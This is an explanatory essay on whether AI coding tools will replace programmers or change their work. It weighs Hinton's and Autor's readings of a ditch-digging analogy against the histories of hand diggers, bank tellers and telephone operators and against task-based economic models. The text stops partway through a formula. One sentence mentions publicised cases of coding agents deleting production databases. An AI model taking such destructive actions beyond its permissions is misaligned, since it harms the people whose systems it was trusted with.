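# The ditch-digging analogy and programming: whether AI replaces programmers or changes their work

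## The ditch-digging analogy and its two readings

The ditch-digging analogy compares what artificial intelligence may do to office workers, and to programmers in particular, with what digging machines did to people who dug by hand. Both readings accept that hand digging nearly disappeared as a trade, and that the people who learned to drive the machines could each move far more earth in a day than any hand digger. They disagree about which part of that history programmers should expect to repeat. Some writers compare programmers to the hand diggers and conclude that programming is nearly finished as a living, while others compare them to the machine drivers and conclude that programmers are about to get much more done and will be no less needed.

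Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, gave the pessimistic version in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He was answering the common reassurance that new technology always brings new jobs, for which the usual example is that many bank tellers kept their jobs after banks installed cash machines. Hinton thought the Industrial Revolution was a better comparison. "You can't have a job digging ditches now", he said, because a machine digs them much better. For "mundane intellectual labor", he expected that "AI is just going to replace everybody".

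Hinton then softened this considerably, adding that replacement may well mean one person with an AI assistant doing the work that ten people did before. That would eliminate nine jobs in ten, but the remaining worker looks very much like an excavator driver. He expected few such workers because AI would do all the mundane thinking, so only someone very skilled could hold a job it couldn't do. Ordinary mental ability would lose its value to employers, as physical strength did.

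Hinton did not mention programmers in that passage. He discussed them on CNN in December 2025, using a different argument. Ma (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, reports that he reasoned from a trend in which AI becomes able to complete tasks twice as long roughly every seven months. Hinton said that coding work that used to take an hour already took minutes, and that in a few years AI would manage software tasks that need a month of labour, so software projects would need very few people. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, now finds an even faster doubling, about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The last step of Hinton's argument is the weakest, because the number of people a project needs depends not only on whether AI can finish a month-long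 task but also on what else those people do and how many projects there are.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, had used the same machines eleven years earlier to argue nearly the reverse. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he describes modern construction workers as something close to cyborgs, who can do an enormous amount of physical work in eight hours with cranes, excavators, arc welders and pneumatic nail guns. Autor acknowledges that a given job needs many fewer workers than it did fifty years before. But he argues that the workers "have not been devalued by this substitution", because a site full of equipment produces nothing without people to operate it. People supply control, guidance and judgement, which become worth more as the machinery gets bigger. Autor writes that someone with a shovel can do only a limited amount of good or harm in a day,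 while someone driving a front-end loader can do far more. If a mistake at the controls is expensive, an employer has reason to pay for someone who rarely makes one.

Autor added a caveat that retellings of the example tend to play down. A construction worker who can use a shovel but not an excavator will generally see wages fall as automation advances. The gains also shrink if customers do not want much more building, or if many newcomers can do the remaining work. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) reworked the argument, made bank tellers the main illustration, mentioned the shovel only in the caveat, and warned that the bank example "should not be taken as paradigmatic". The same article states that earth-moving equipment displaced manual labour from construction. Autor's text therefore contains both readings, and the optimistic one applies only to some of the workers.

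There are two reasons to be careful with Autor's argument. First, an economist objects in Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* (2015) that Autor shows machines raising output per worker, but pay in standard theory depends on marginal product, the extra output from one more hour of work. Second, the argument dates from 2014, when Autor wrote that control, guidance and judgement had no machine substitutes. He explained this by what he called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi: people know more than they can tell, and engineers cannot program a computer to do what nobody can spell out. His examples of such tasks included writing a persuasive paragraph. Language models, which learn from examples instead of following written-out rules, can now do that.

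In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) extend the construction comparison to software. They compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, with AI doing most of the cognitive work while the human mostly supervises it and keeps it under control. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it (design and coding), and delivering it, which includes testing, checking and maintenance. They argue that AI has reduced the work of execution and left the other two stages largely unchanged. They expect humans to keep supervising partly because present-day AI is too unreliable to leave alone. Even if that changes, society can still require supervision through liability law, regulation and professional norms, protections that Autor's construction worker did not need. Some commentators think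 firms will stop paying for supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the publicised disasters, such as agents deleting production databases, get attention because they are unusual.

Digging has no prominent earlier history as an image for programming. Economists have an older joke about it, usually credited to Milton Friedman, who is supposed to have seen workers digging a canal with shovels to preserve jobs and asked why they weren't using spoons. O'Toole (2011), in *Topical Quote about creating jobs by digging with spoons instead of shovels*, found it credited to the Canadian politician William Aberhart in 1935, and The Daily Economy's *Want Progress?* traces its first printing to Philadelphia in 1901. That joke is about make-work, though, and in discussions of programming the comparison appears casually. A forum commenter, keyle, observed that nobody calls builders "vibe builders"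 for using earth-moving machines, a criticism of "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what to build without checking the code. A blogger, teaiops, wrote a sour parable about a professional digger who has to switch to an excavator. The holes come out five times bigger and ten times faster, but the machine sometimes breaks a pipe, and the digger spends more and more time on fuel, permits and repairs.

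Programmers more often compare AI with their own earlier tools. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* describes how programming moved from wiring circuits by hand to flipping switches, then to assembly language and languages such as Fortran, and how each step changed programming without ending it. D. Richard Hipp, a database developer whom Willison (2026) quotes, makes the same point about SQL, a database query language that took over work COBOL programmers used to do. In these examples, the people who wrote programs the old way, or others much like them, went on to write programs the new way. Hinton compares programmers with ditch diggers, who could not count on making the same transition.

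### One programmer's week

An example helps keep the terms in this argument apart. Suppose a programmer works for a company that sells booking software to vets. In a forty-hour week, she spends fourteen hours writing code and tests, eight tracking down faults, six reviewing colleagues' changes before release, eight talking to customers and managers about what to build, and four releasing new versions and checking that they work. These figures are invented but plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which coding took between 9 and 61 per cent of developers' time, depending on the study.

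Each of these pieces of work is a *task*. Her *job* is the set of tasks the company pays her to do, and her *occupation* is everyone with the same sort of job, which is what official statistics count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "programmers" separately from "software engineers". Roughly, the programmers only execute, while the engineers also decide and deliver. People often call both "programmers" in everyday speech. The narrower occupation has been shrinking for years, so a headline about vanishing programmers can be true even while the number of people paid to make software rises.

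If an AI tool cuts the fourteen hours to two, which she spends describing what she wants, it has taken over work she used to do. This is *substitution*. Her other tasks may also gain value, which is *complementarity*. If she realises on Monday that vets want reminders sent by text message, customers can have the feature by Wednesday instead of next month, so a good idea benefits them sooner. A bad idea also reaches them sooner. The same tool can have both effects in the same week, so it is a mistake to ask whether AI substitutes for programmers or complements them as if it had to be one.

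*Judgement* means deciding what should be built, which trade-offs to accept and whether a result is good enough. She uses it in the eight hours of meetings, but also when she reads a colleague's change and decides that it will be very hard to maintain. She also used it in the fourteen hours of coding, in small choices such as how to store an appointment that somebody cancels twice. When the tool does the coding, she no longer makes those choices unless she goes back and checks the code.

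If nothing else changes, the same output now takes twenty-eight hours instead of forty. The company can ship about 1.4 times as much software with the staff it has, or the same amount with 30 per cent less labour, and the change in her week doesn't determine which it will do.

### What the tools do

The ditch-digging analogy applies differently to the two kinds of AI tool that programmers use. A *coding assistant* suggests or explains code while a person writes it, like a better shovel for someone who is still digging. A *coding agent* takes a task described in words and carries it out over many steps with little human input. Willison (2026), in *58 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, defines an agent as software that acts as a harness for a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code, and gives it tools to call. The harness opens files the model requests, runs tests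 on the changes it proposes, and returns the results so that it can try again if a test fails. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, study assistants and agents as separate technologies that firms adopt at different times.

By late 2026 AI wrote most of the new code at leading AI companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI produced 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in April 2026, with human developers reviewing it. The Next Web gives 80 per cent for Anthropic, while the headline of another article on the same company report, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a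 Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who guessed that AI generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

A share of code covers only the fourteen hours in the example, and the other twenty-six can look quite different. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in one August 2026 document that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code going into its products, but that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that a month later the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent. Leading is closer to driving the excavator than to digging, and that share, though well below the share of code, is no longer small.

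### What would decide between the readings

Part of the disagreement arises because people use the analogy to answer different questions. Hinton and Autor agree that workers do badly when their only marketable skill is the one the machine has taken over. In software, these are the people who turn someone else's detailed specification into code. Autor says the worker who runs the machine can do well. Hinton describes the same worker, one person doing the work of ten, but focuses on the other nine. The analogy doesn't show what happens to the size of the industry, since very productive operators could make up a trade a tenth of its old size or one larger than before.

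Which picture fits programming therefore depends on several facts:

- How much of the work AI takes over, counted in hours of a real programmer's week and including the checking that AI's output makes necessary.
- Whether an extra hour of the remaining work becomes worth more to an employer. That is the marginal product question, and output per head cannot answer it.
- How much more software people buy as it gets cheaper. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. The company with the vets has to ship about 1.4 times as much to keep its programmers' hours where they were. Hinton accepts that health care would expand in this way but thinks most jobs are different.
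- Where the bottleneck is, meaning the slowest necessary step, which limits output however fast the others become. If that step is review or deciding what to build, cheap code alone adds little.
- Who can do the remaining work, and how they learn it. A hand digger could in principle take a course on excavators. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes research by Annie Vella on 158 professional engineers, who reported a shift from creating things towards verifying them, which Vella calls supervisory engineering work. Whether a beginner can learn to supervise code without having written much of it is an open question, and it bears on whom firms hire.
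- Whether the machine stays a machine that needs a driver. An excavator has never got better at deciding where the ditch should go. AI systems have been improving at tasks of that sort, and if they come to match people at them, Autor's operator is in the same position as the hand digger.

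## What machines did to ditch diggers, bank tellers and telephone operators

American contractors had digging machines for most of a century before hand digging died out. Otis patented a steam shovel in about 1840, and railway builders adopted it after 1865, but it was heavy and paid for itself only on big jobs. Jerome (1934), in *Mechanization in Industry*, found no substantial movement towards machinery in the building trades before 1900. On smaller sites men dug with picks and shovels or drove horse-drawn scrapers. In 1919 McDaniel's engineering handbook, *Excavation Machinery, Methods and Costs*, still recommended scrapers for most jobs under about 50,000 cubic yards.

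### What a digger and a machine could move

A cubic yard of earth weighs more than a tonne. McDaniel estimated that a labourer could shovel ten to fifteen cubic yards of loose soil onto a platform or wagon in a ten-hour day, or five to eight of dense clay. Digging deep trenches was slower because the men at the bottom could not throw the earth clear, so they threw it up to a platform and another man threw it on from there. Wilson (1912), in *Methods of Trench Excavation*, an engineering thesis from the University of Illinois, put the average at 5.7 cubic yards per man per day in a trench eight feet deep and 2.5 in one twenty feet deep.

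Wilson also recorded a trenching machine in Clearing, Illinois, that dug with buckets on an endless chain. It averaged 220 cubic yards a day in a trench of just over eight feet. Seven people worked with it: an operator, an engineer who also tended the fire, a driver who brought coal and water, and four labourers who laid runways and set the logs that anchored the machine. *Early Operating Costs Included Coal and Mule Feed* (Construction Equipment, 2015) gives the normal output of a 1910s railway steam shovel on open ground as 1,700 cubic yards a day with nine people, or 1,000 in stiff clay with eleven.

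| Work | One person by hand, cubic yards a day | Machine and crew, cubic yards a day | Per member of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trench about 8 feet deep | 5.7 | 220 (7 people) | 31 |
| Open digging, ordinary soil | 10–15 | 1,700 (9 people) | 189 |
| Open digging, stiff clay | 5–8 | 1,000 (11 people) | 91 |

The trenching machine made each worker five or six times as productive, and the steam shovel perhaps eleven to nineteen times. These ratios are rough because Wilson calculated his hand figure from an assumed ten cubic yards a day, and McDaniel's labourer lifted soil that was already loosened, while the steam shovel broke its own ground. Both columns leave out hauling the earth away.

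The savings in money were more uneven than the savings in labour. By hand, the eight-foot trench cost 35 cents a cubic yard at Wilson's prices. The machine did it for about 27 cents, only a fifth less, because the contractor had to pay rent, a charge on every yard, coal and higher wages. Breakdowns and other delays kept the machine idle for more than half of its 154 hours on the job. The steam shovel brought the cost down to about three cents, while loading by hand would have cost twelve to eighteen at the $1.75 a day that labourers on such jobs earned. A contractor therefore had a much stronger reason to buy a machine for a railway cutting than for a short sewer trench.

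Smaller, handier machines eventually changed that. According to Jerome, one group of manufacturers sold 485 contractors' power shovels in the first decade of the century, 2,715 in the second and over 4,000 in the next five years. Caterpillar tracks let the shovels move around a site, and petrol engines removed the need to get up steam an hour before work. Even so, more than half of 49 building contractors interviewed in 1925 said they had made no labour-saving changes since 1920. Trenching machines spread during the 1920s and were commonplace for three decades, according to Construction Equipment's *Cleveland Trencher*, until the loader-backhoe, a tractor with a hydraulic digging arm, began taking over much of their market in the 1950s. The hydraulic excavator now familiar on building sites is a larger relative of the loader-backhoe.

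### What became of the diggers

Bulk digging by hand is nearly gone, except in places that are awkward for machines. Wilson's trenching machines could not work in quicksand or among boulders, large roots and pipes, and people still have to dig by hand around buried gas mains. In 2008, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still listed digging trenches among construction labourers' duties, alongside operating a variety of equipment.

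The job at Clearing is a small example of how machines changed the trade. The machine and its crew of seven dug as much in an average day as 39 hand diggers would have at 5.7 cubic yards each. The operator earned $5 a day, the engineer $3.50 and the four labourers $2.50 each, compared with the $2 that Wilson assumed for a hand digger. This fits the usual story, in which fewer and better-paid workers replace the diggers, but only two of the seven had jobs like that of Autor's skilled machine operator. Most of the others were still labourers, paid a little more than hand diggers to do odd jobs around the machine.

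It is hard to say how many diggers became operators. Driving a steam shovel required knowledge of engines, which digging by hand did not teach, and there were far fewer operator jobs than diggers. Jerome's researchers did not trace what displaced men did next, even in the factories they inspected. The operators' crews shrank too. One contractor who replaced a steam crane with a petrol one needed one fewer man.

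Some digging jobs disappeared without anyone losing a job. Before the First World War, an average of 685,531 immigrants a year came to the United States from southern and eastern Europe and Asia, and many of them did this kind of work. Jerome's immigration table in *Labor* shows the quota for the same regions at 21,847 by 1925. Jerome writes that some people wanted the limits loosened to relieve a feared shortage of labour, while others expected machinery to fill the gap. Digging was also unpopular. Wilson repeats the machine makers' claim that "men will do almost any kind of work other than dig trenches". They had machines to sell, but the claim is not implausible.

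Jerome called the loss of jobs in this way *constructive displacement*, meaning that a machine does work that extra people would otherwise have been hired to do, rather than work that existing employees were already doing. He collected 356 labour-saving changes from factories. These had removed 5,572 workers from the crews concerned, but the same crews were now producing more, and the factories would have needed about 8,600 more people than they had to produce that much by the old methods. Roughly a third of the workers saved had therefore never been hired.

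Digging is one of many steps in construction, and the effect of mechanizing it is hard to see in industry-wide productivity figures. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, cites an estimate that construction output per hour rose only 1.1-fold between 1947 and 2010, against 8.6-fold in manufacturing. Building 100 square feet of house took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and takes about 86.5 now. Autor remarked in 2014 that a given construction job needs many fewer workers than it did fifty years earlier, but this apparently isn't true of houses. Modern houses are better, with more bathrooms and stronger frames, so the same hours do produce more. Productivity also rose until about the 1960s, so the machines may have had most of their effect before the flat period began. But Potter's main explanation for the flat productivity is that every site is different and that an improvement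 in one step tends to add costs in another.

An industry whose output per worker barely grows has to hire in order to build more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,250,200 construction labourers and helpers in 2010, and its current *Construction Laborers and Helpers* page lists 1,599,800 in 2023. Some of that 28 per cent rise is recovery, because 2010 came soon after the housing crash. A century after the steam shovel, there is still plenty of construction work for people who don't drive machines, but it still pays less than the skilled trades. Labourers and helpers earned a median of $46,050 in 2024. In May 2025, the Bureau put the median for all construction and extraction occupations at $59,540, and for all US occupations at $50,980.

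### Bank tellers

Economists more often cite bank tellers, whose numbers grew as cash machines spread. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) dates the first US cash machine to 1969, with about 100,000 in place by 1990. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). James Bessen made this pattern famous in his book *Learning by Doing*. President Obama, however, cited cash machines in 2011 as technology that let businesses manage with fewer workers.

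Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at $1.07 with a human teller and 27 cents at an ATM. An average urban branch went from about 21 tellers to about 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Autor, whom Oks quotes, says that the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent between 1988 and 2004, and that deregulation encouraged this, since the law had previously limited where banks could open.

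Cheaper branches alone do not seem to explain why the number of bank tellers held up. If tellers per branch fall from 21 to 13, a bank needs about 62 per cent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. With 40 per cent more, it has around 13 per cent fewer tellers. The figures are rounded and cover different years, and tellers outside the cities may account for part of the gap. The total grew by only 27,000, or about 5 per cent, in seventeen years, and Oks notes that tellers became a smaller share of all workers.

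Then the number fell. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a drop of half in twelve years. (Other counts are much higher. The University of Michigan's Ford School, in *Automated Teller Machine*, gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. Oks counts only full-time tellers, so nobody should join the two series into one curve. It also makes Oks's claim that there are now far fewer tellers than when the cash machine arrived harder to settle than he suggests.)

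Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in teller jobs after 2010. Cash machines had saturated the market long before then, so a delayed effect is unlikely. The financial crisis is also an unlikely cause, because teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. Smartphones, however, let customers deposit a cheque or check a balance from home. The number of branches per head peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent, mostly in the wealthier areas that were likely to take up digital banking first. Oks concludes that smartphones removed the reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines had taken over some of the tasks done there.

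This argument rests mostly on timing, though the pattern across richer and poorer areas supports it. Branch closures also can't explain the whole decline, because the number of tellers fell by half and the number of branches fell by much less. The remaining branches must have employed fewer tellers each, or fewer full-time ones. Fewer visits would have the same effect, so the gap doesn't refute Oks, but it does mean that phones took over some of tellers' tasks as well as causing branches to close.

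Bessen's book is now used to deny the decline in bank teller jobs, but it came out in 2015, when that decline was about five years old.

### Telephone operators

In a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by hand. With a dial telephone, the caller's dialling drove mechanical switches that made the connection. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women in the early 1900s. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of the US network.

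AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches at different times in different cities. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing to separate the effect of the switches from other influences on young women's work, including the Depression. The switches eliminated most operator jobs but did not reduce overall employment among the young women who came of age afterwards, because middle-skill clerical work and lower-skill service work grew, some of it in new occupations.

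The women already working as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a decade after the change, these women were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or not working at all. They used genealogical records to link individuals from one census to the next, which is otherwise difficult when women change their surnames on marrying. In their shorter brief, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, they write that people in the 1920s and 1930s were wrong to fear that opportunities for the young had gone for good, but that automation was not entirely benign for the workers whose jobs it took.

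The telephone operator case has the best evidence of the three, since the data follow individual people and include a comparison group. But it is a fairly mild test, because each city lost one occupation while its offices, shops and restaurants kept hiring. Young women who would have become operators could become typists instead, since dial telephones did not automate typing. AI tools can do much of the clerical work as well as much of the coding, so would-be programmers may find that related occupations are shrinking too.

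Jerome noted in 1934 that the national number of telephone operators had increased despite the spread of the dial. People were making more calls, and the exchanges that AT&T had not yet converted still needed staff. Anyone who judged the technology by total employment at that point would have wrongly concluded that it did not threaten operators' jobs.

### The 1950 census count

Reassuring articles about automation often cite another of Bessen's findings. Of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had since eliminated only one, the elevator operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950* reports that another 32 disappeared because demand for the service fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, and five because the technology became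 obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

The count covers only cases where machines took over every task in an occupation and the title disappeared. It is good evidence that this is rare. But an occupation that loses nine in ten of its workers stays on the list, and telephone operators were still on it sixty years later. The total of one also excludes telegraph operators, whose disappearance is classed as obsolescence because a different technology replaced the whole service. Under Oks's account, bank tellers are heading the same way, and if they vanished, a strict classifier might call that obsolescence too.

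The choice of 1950 also matters, because by then contractors had been buying power shovels in quantity for thirty years and AT&T had converted much of its network to dial. The disappearance of ditch digging as a trade could not have shown up in the table in any case, because the census grouped ditch diggers with other labourers, and labourers still exist.

Automatic elevators existed from 1900, but Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable riding in one without an operator. Once they did, operators had no other tasks.

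### What separated the cases, and what can be seen in programming

How a machine affected workers depended largely on what else their jobs involved. Automatic switches left local telephone operators with little to do, and push-button elevators left elevator operators with nothing. Bank tellers still had customers to serve and products to sell. Mechanized digging also left valuable work for people, but it was a different job, and most diggers were unlikely to get it.

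Judging roughly by how programmers spend their hours, experienced programmers are closer to the tellers of 1990 than to the diggers of 1920. The tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor call deciding and delivering already took up much of the week before AI, and they are closer to a programmer's existing skills than driving a steam shovel was to digging. Johnson (2026), in *Stop Using the ATM-Didn't-Kill-Jobs Story to Reassure Developers About AI*, reaches the same conclusion less confidently, saying that developers resemble bank tellers "only just" and that the gap is closing. He disputes Oks's rule that automating tasks rarely removes a job, citing hand weavers, typing pools and switchboard operators, whose work machines did more cheaply.

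Johnson also suggests that programmers watch for companies redesigning their work around coding agents. Most agents still work inside routines designed for people, such as a colleague reading each change before release. He describes newer debugging tools that collect machine-readable data, sort it before any human looks and present a ranked list of likely causes. The engineer then decides which failures matter instead of finding out what broke. If firms rebuild more of their work in this way, the remaining tasks will shrink, though no single announcement will mark the change. His evidence is a few tools and an extrapolation, but the sign is sensible because banks never reorganised their branches around cash machines.

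Demand also differed, and one company's experience of it can mislead. Jerome pointed out in 1934 that one factory can install a labour-saving machine and keep its whole crew by taking customers from its rivals, but all the factories in an industry cannot do so unless the total market grows. A software company that adopts coding agents and keeps hiring may likewise be taking customers from its rivals. Johnson thinks that when five engineers can do the work of fifty, firms mostly won't rehire the other forty-five to build ten times as much. The history of bank tellers doesn't settle the question, because changes in banking law helped their market expand and software has no obvious equivalent.

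The end of the tellers' good years was harder to foresee because the cause, the phone, came from outside the job, and measuring tellers' tasks in 2005 would not have revealed it. The equivalent for programmers would be customers who no longer want a program, because an AI system gives them the result directly, or who make their own. Johnson suggests that office workers could come to write software in passing, much as managers use Excel without being spreadsheet professionals. The best measure to track would be how much software people get without a programmer, since employment figures for programmers will show the change only late.

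Layoffs are also a poor gauge of AI's effect on employment. Since March 2025 New York State has asked companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that by late May 2026 only the coffee firm Nespresso had done so, covering 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. This evidence is somewhat weak because employers have little reason to volunteer the information. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor say AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, which is what Jerome called constructive displacement. AT&T's switches hurt the women already working as telephone operators, while the next cohort found other work. If software firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, the beginners will be hurt instead, and their prospects will depend on what other employers want from them.

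The telephone study's method may be the most useful part to copy. Firms are adopting coding agents at different dates, just as cities received the dial at different dates, so economists can compare early adopters with late ones without waiting for national employment to change. However, firms choose when to adopt, and early adopters may already have been growing faster or cutting costs harder than the rest. That makes the comparison less reliable than one between cities, whose residents had no say in when the switches arrived.

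## How automating part of a job changes the value of the rest

Bank tellers and telephone operators fared differently largely because of the work that remained after each job was partly automated. Economists study this with the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced it in 2003 to explain how computers were changing office work. Computers took over tasks that follow explicit rules, such as adding up a ledger, and people kept the rest.

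The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who extended the model, separate several effects of automation. A machine that takes over a task pushes people out of it, which they call the displacement effect. On its own this lowers pay, because the same number of people compete for fewer tasks. But the machine also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both create more work in the tasks that machines can't do. Over longer periods, industries also come up with new tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

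These effects need not cancel out. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that new tasks always raise the labour share, the fraction of an industry's income that goes to its workers, and that automation always lowers it. An hour's pay is the labour share multiplied by the income that an hour of work brings in. If automation cuts the share from 60 to 45 per cent, income per hour has to rise by a third for pay to return to its earlier level. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces is therefore bad for them. The trenching machine at Clearing came close to this, lowering the cost of a trench by only a fifth. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

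Software has often created new tasks. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and colleagues, who found that new work pays a premium because the expertise it needs is scarce. Setting limits on what a coding agent may access or change, or writing tests that catch its typical mistakes, could be such work.

### A forty-hour week

Suppose a feature takes a programmer ten hours, four of them writing code and six deciding what to build and checking that it works. The programmer finishes four features in a forty-hour week. If an AI tool cuts the coding time to nothing, each feature takes six hours and the programmer finishes 6.7 a week, a gain of 67 per cent.

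If a tool removes a share *s* of the time a job takes, the same hours produce at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Computer engineers use this rule, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine. Output gets close to the limit long before the tool is perfect. For a programmer who spends 40% of the week coding and finishes four features, a tool that doubles coding speed raises output to five features a week, and one that speeds it up tenfold raises output to 6.25. Removing coding time entirely would raise it only to about 6.67.

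For one person with an AI assistant to do the work of ten, as Geoffrey Hinton describes, the assistant would have to take over nine-tenths of the work (*s* = 0.9). No study puts coding anywhere near that share of a programmer's time, so the assistant would also have to do much of the deciding and checking. Fred Brooks made a similar argument forty years ago in *No Silver Bullet*. He separated the difficulties caused by clumsy tools from the difficulty of working out what a program should do, and argued that no tool would bring a tenfold gain because tools help only with the first kind.

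The same arithmetic gives a different impression if AI does go on to take over other tasks.

| Human hours left in each feature | Features in a forty-hour week | Gain over the original four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | – |
| 6 | 6.7 | 67% |
| 4 | 10 | 150% |
| 2 | 20 | 400% |
| 1 | 40 | 900% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 1,900% |
| 0 | no longer limited by the programmer | – |

Automating the first four hours of work on a feature adds 2.7 features a week, while automating a single hour when only two are left adds 20. Output per programmer therefore climbs faster and faster until the last task is automated, and then the company doesn't need the programmer at all. A large rise in output doesn't by itself show whether programmers will keep working with the new tools, as excavator drivers do, or will be replaced after a few more tasks are automated, as hand diggers were. The table also doesn't show how many programmers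 a company will employ along the way, which depends on how many more features its customers want at a lower price.

### How much of the week is coding

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 9 to 61 per cent for the share of time programmers spend coding. If coding took no time, programmers could produce at most 1.1 to 2.6 times as much, which is too wide a range to be of much use. The 9 to 61 per cent range comes from a review of earlier research in *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, who also collected 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft and found that they "spend little time on development".

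Much of the disagreement about how much time developers spend coding comes from what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several surveys and reports that coding takes 11 to 16 per cent of the week when developers are given a detailed list of activities, but over 60 per cent when "coding" includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2018) describe two older studies that also disagree. Developers spent most of their time coding in one and reading documentation in the other.

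In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024, asking them to divide their previous week among sixteen activities. Coding took 11 per cent of the week, slightly less than meetings and communication, and the developers would have liked it to take 20 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the people invited answered, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive, so the results may not be typical. If coding takes 11 per cent of the week, reducing that time to zero would raise output by only 12 per cent.

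*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) has a much smaller sample of 21 developers, who estimated that they spent 29 per cent of the week writing code, 14 per cent debugging and 10 per cent running tests. If AI takes over only the writing, the whole job can get at most 1.4 times faster. If it takes over all three tasks, the limit is 2.1 times. The higher limit seems fairer for coding agents, since they also test and debug. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that writing code was never the bottleneck therefore applies more strongly to coding assistants than to agents.

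The formula also assumes that the other six hours don't change. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers at two points in time whether the tools had changed how long they spent on each activity, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same". The average for creating software fell from 2.51 to 2.40, while the average for reviewing code rose from 2.93 to 3.16, or from slightly less time than before AI to slightly more. These shifts are small enough to be chance. But in the example week, one extra hour of checking per feature would cut output from 6.7 features to 5.7, and four extra hours would erase the gain.

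An hour of deciding and checking may also be more tiring than an hour of coding. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that supervising agents leaves Simon Willison, a well-known developer, mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. If that is common, a programmer can't fill all sixteen freed hours with more deciding and checking, and the estimate of 6.7 features is optimistic.

### When each step depends on the others

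In the example week, the remaining tasks are as valuable as before, and there is more time for them. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, gives a reason why each task could become more valuable. In the model, production is a chain of steps, and the value of the product depends on the quality of all the steps multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the rest.

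Autor argued in 2015 that when machines make some steps of a job more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps gain value. He used a model in which a job succeeds only if every step works. Suppose a job has five steps, and a programmer does one that works 80 per cent of the time but would work 90 per cent of the time with more care. If the other four steps each work half the time, all four work only about one time in sixteen, so her extra care adds just 0.6 percentage points to the job's chance of success. If the other four each work 90 per cent of the time, the same care adds 6.6 points, about ten times as much.

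Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to the tasks inside one job. A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the time it gets multiplied by *a*, the worker's skill. With the hours shared evenly, output is

(*a* × *h*/*n*)ⁿ

If machines of quality *θ* take over *k* of the tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over those that are left, and output becomes

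*θ*ᵏ × (*a* × *h*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

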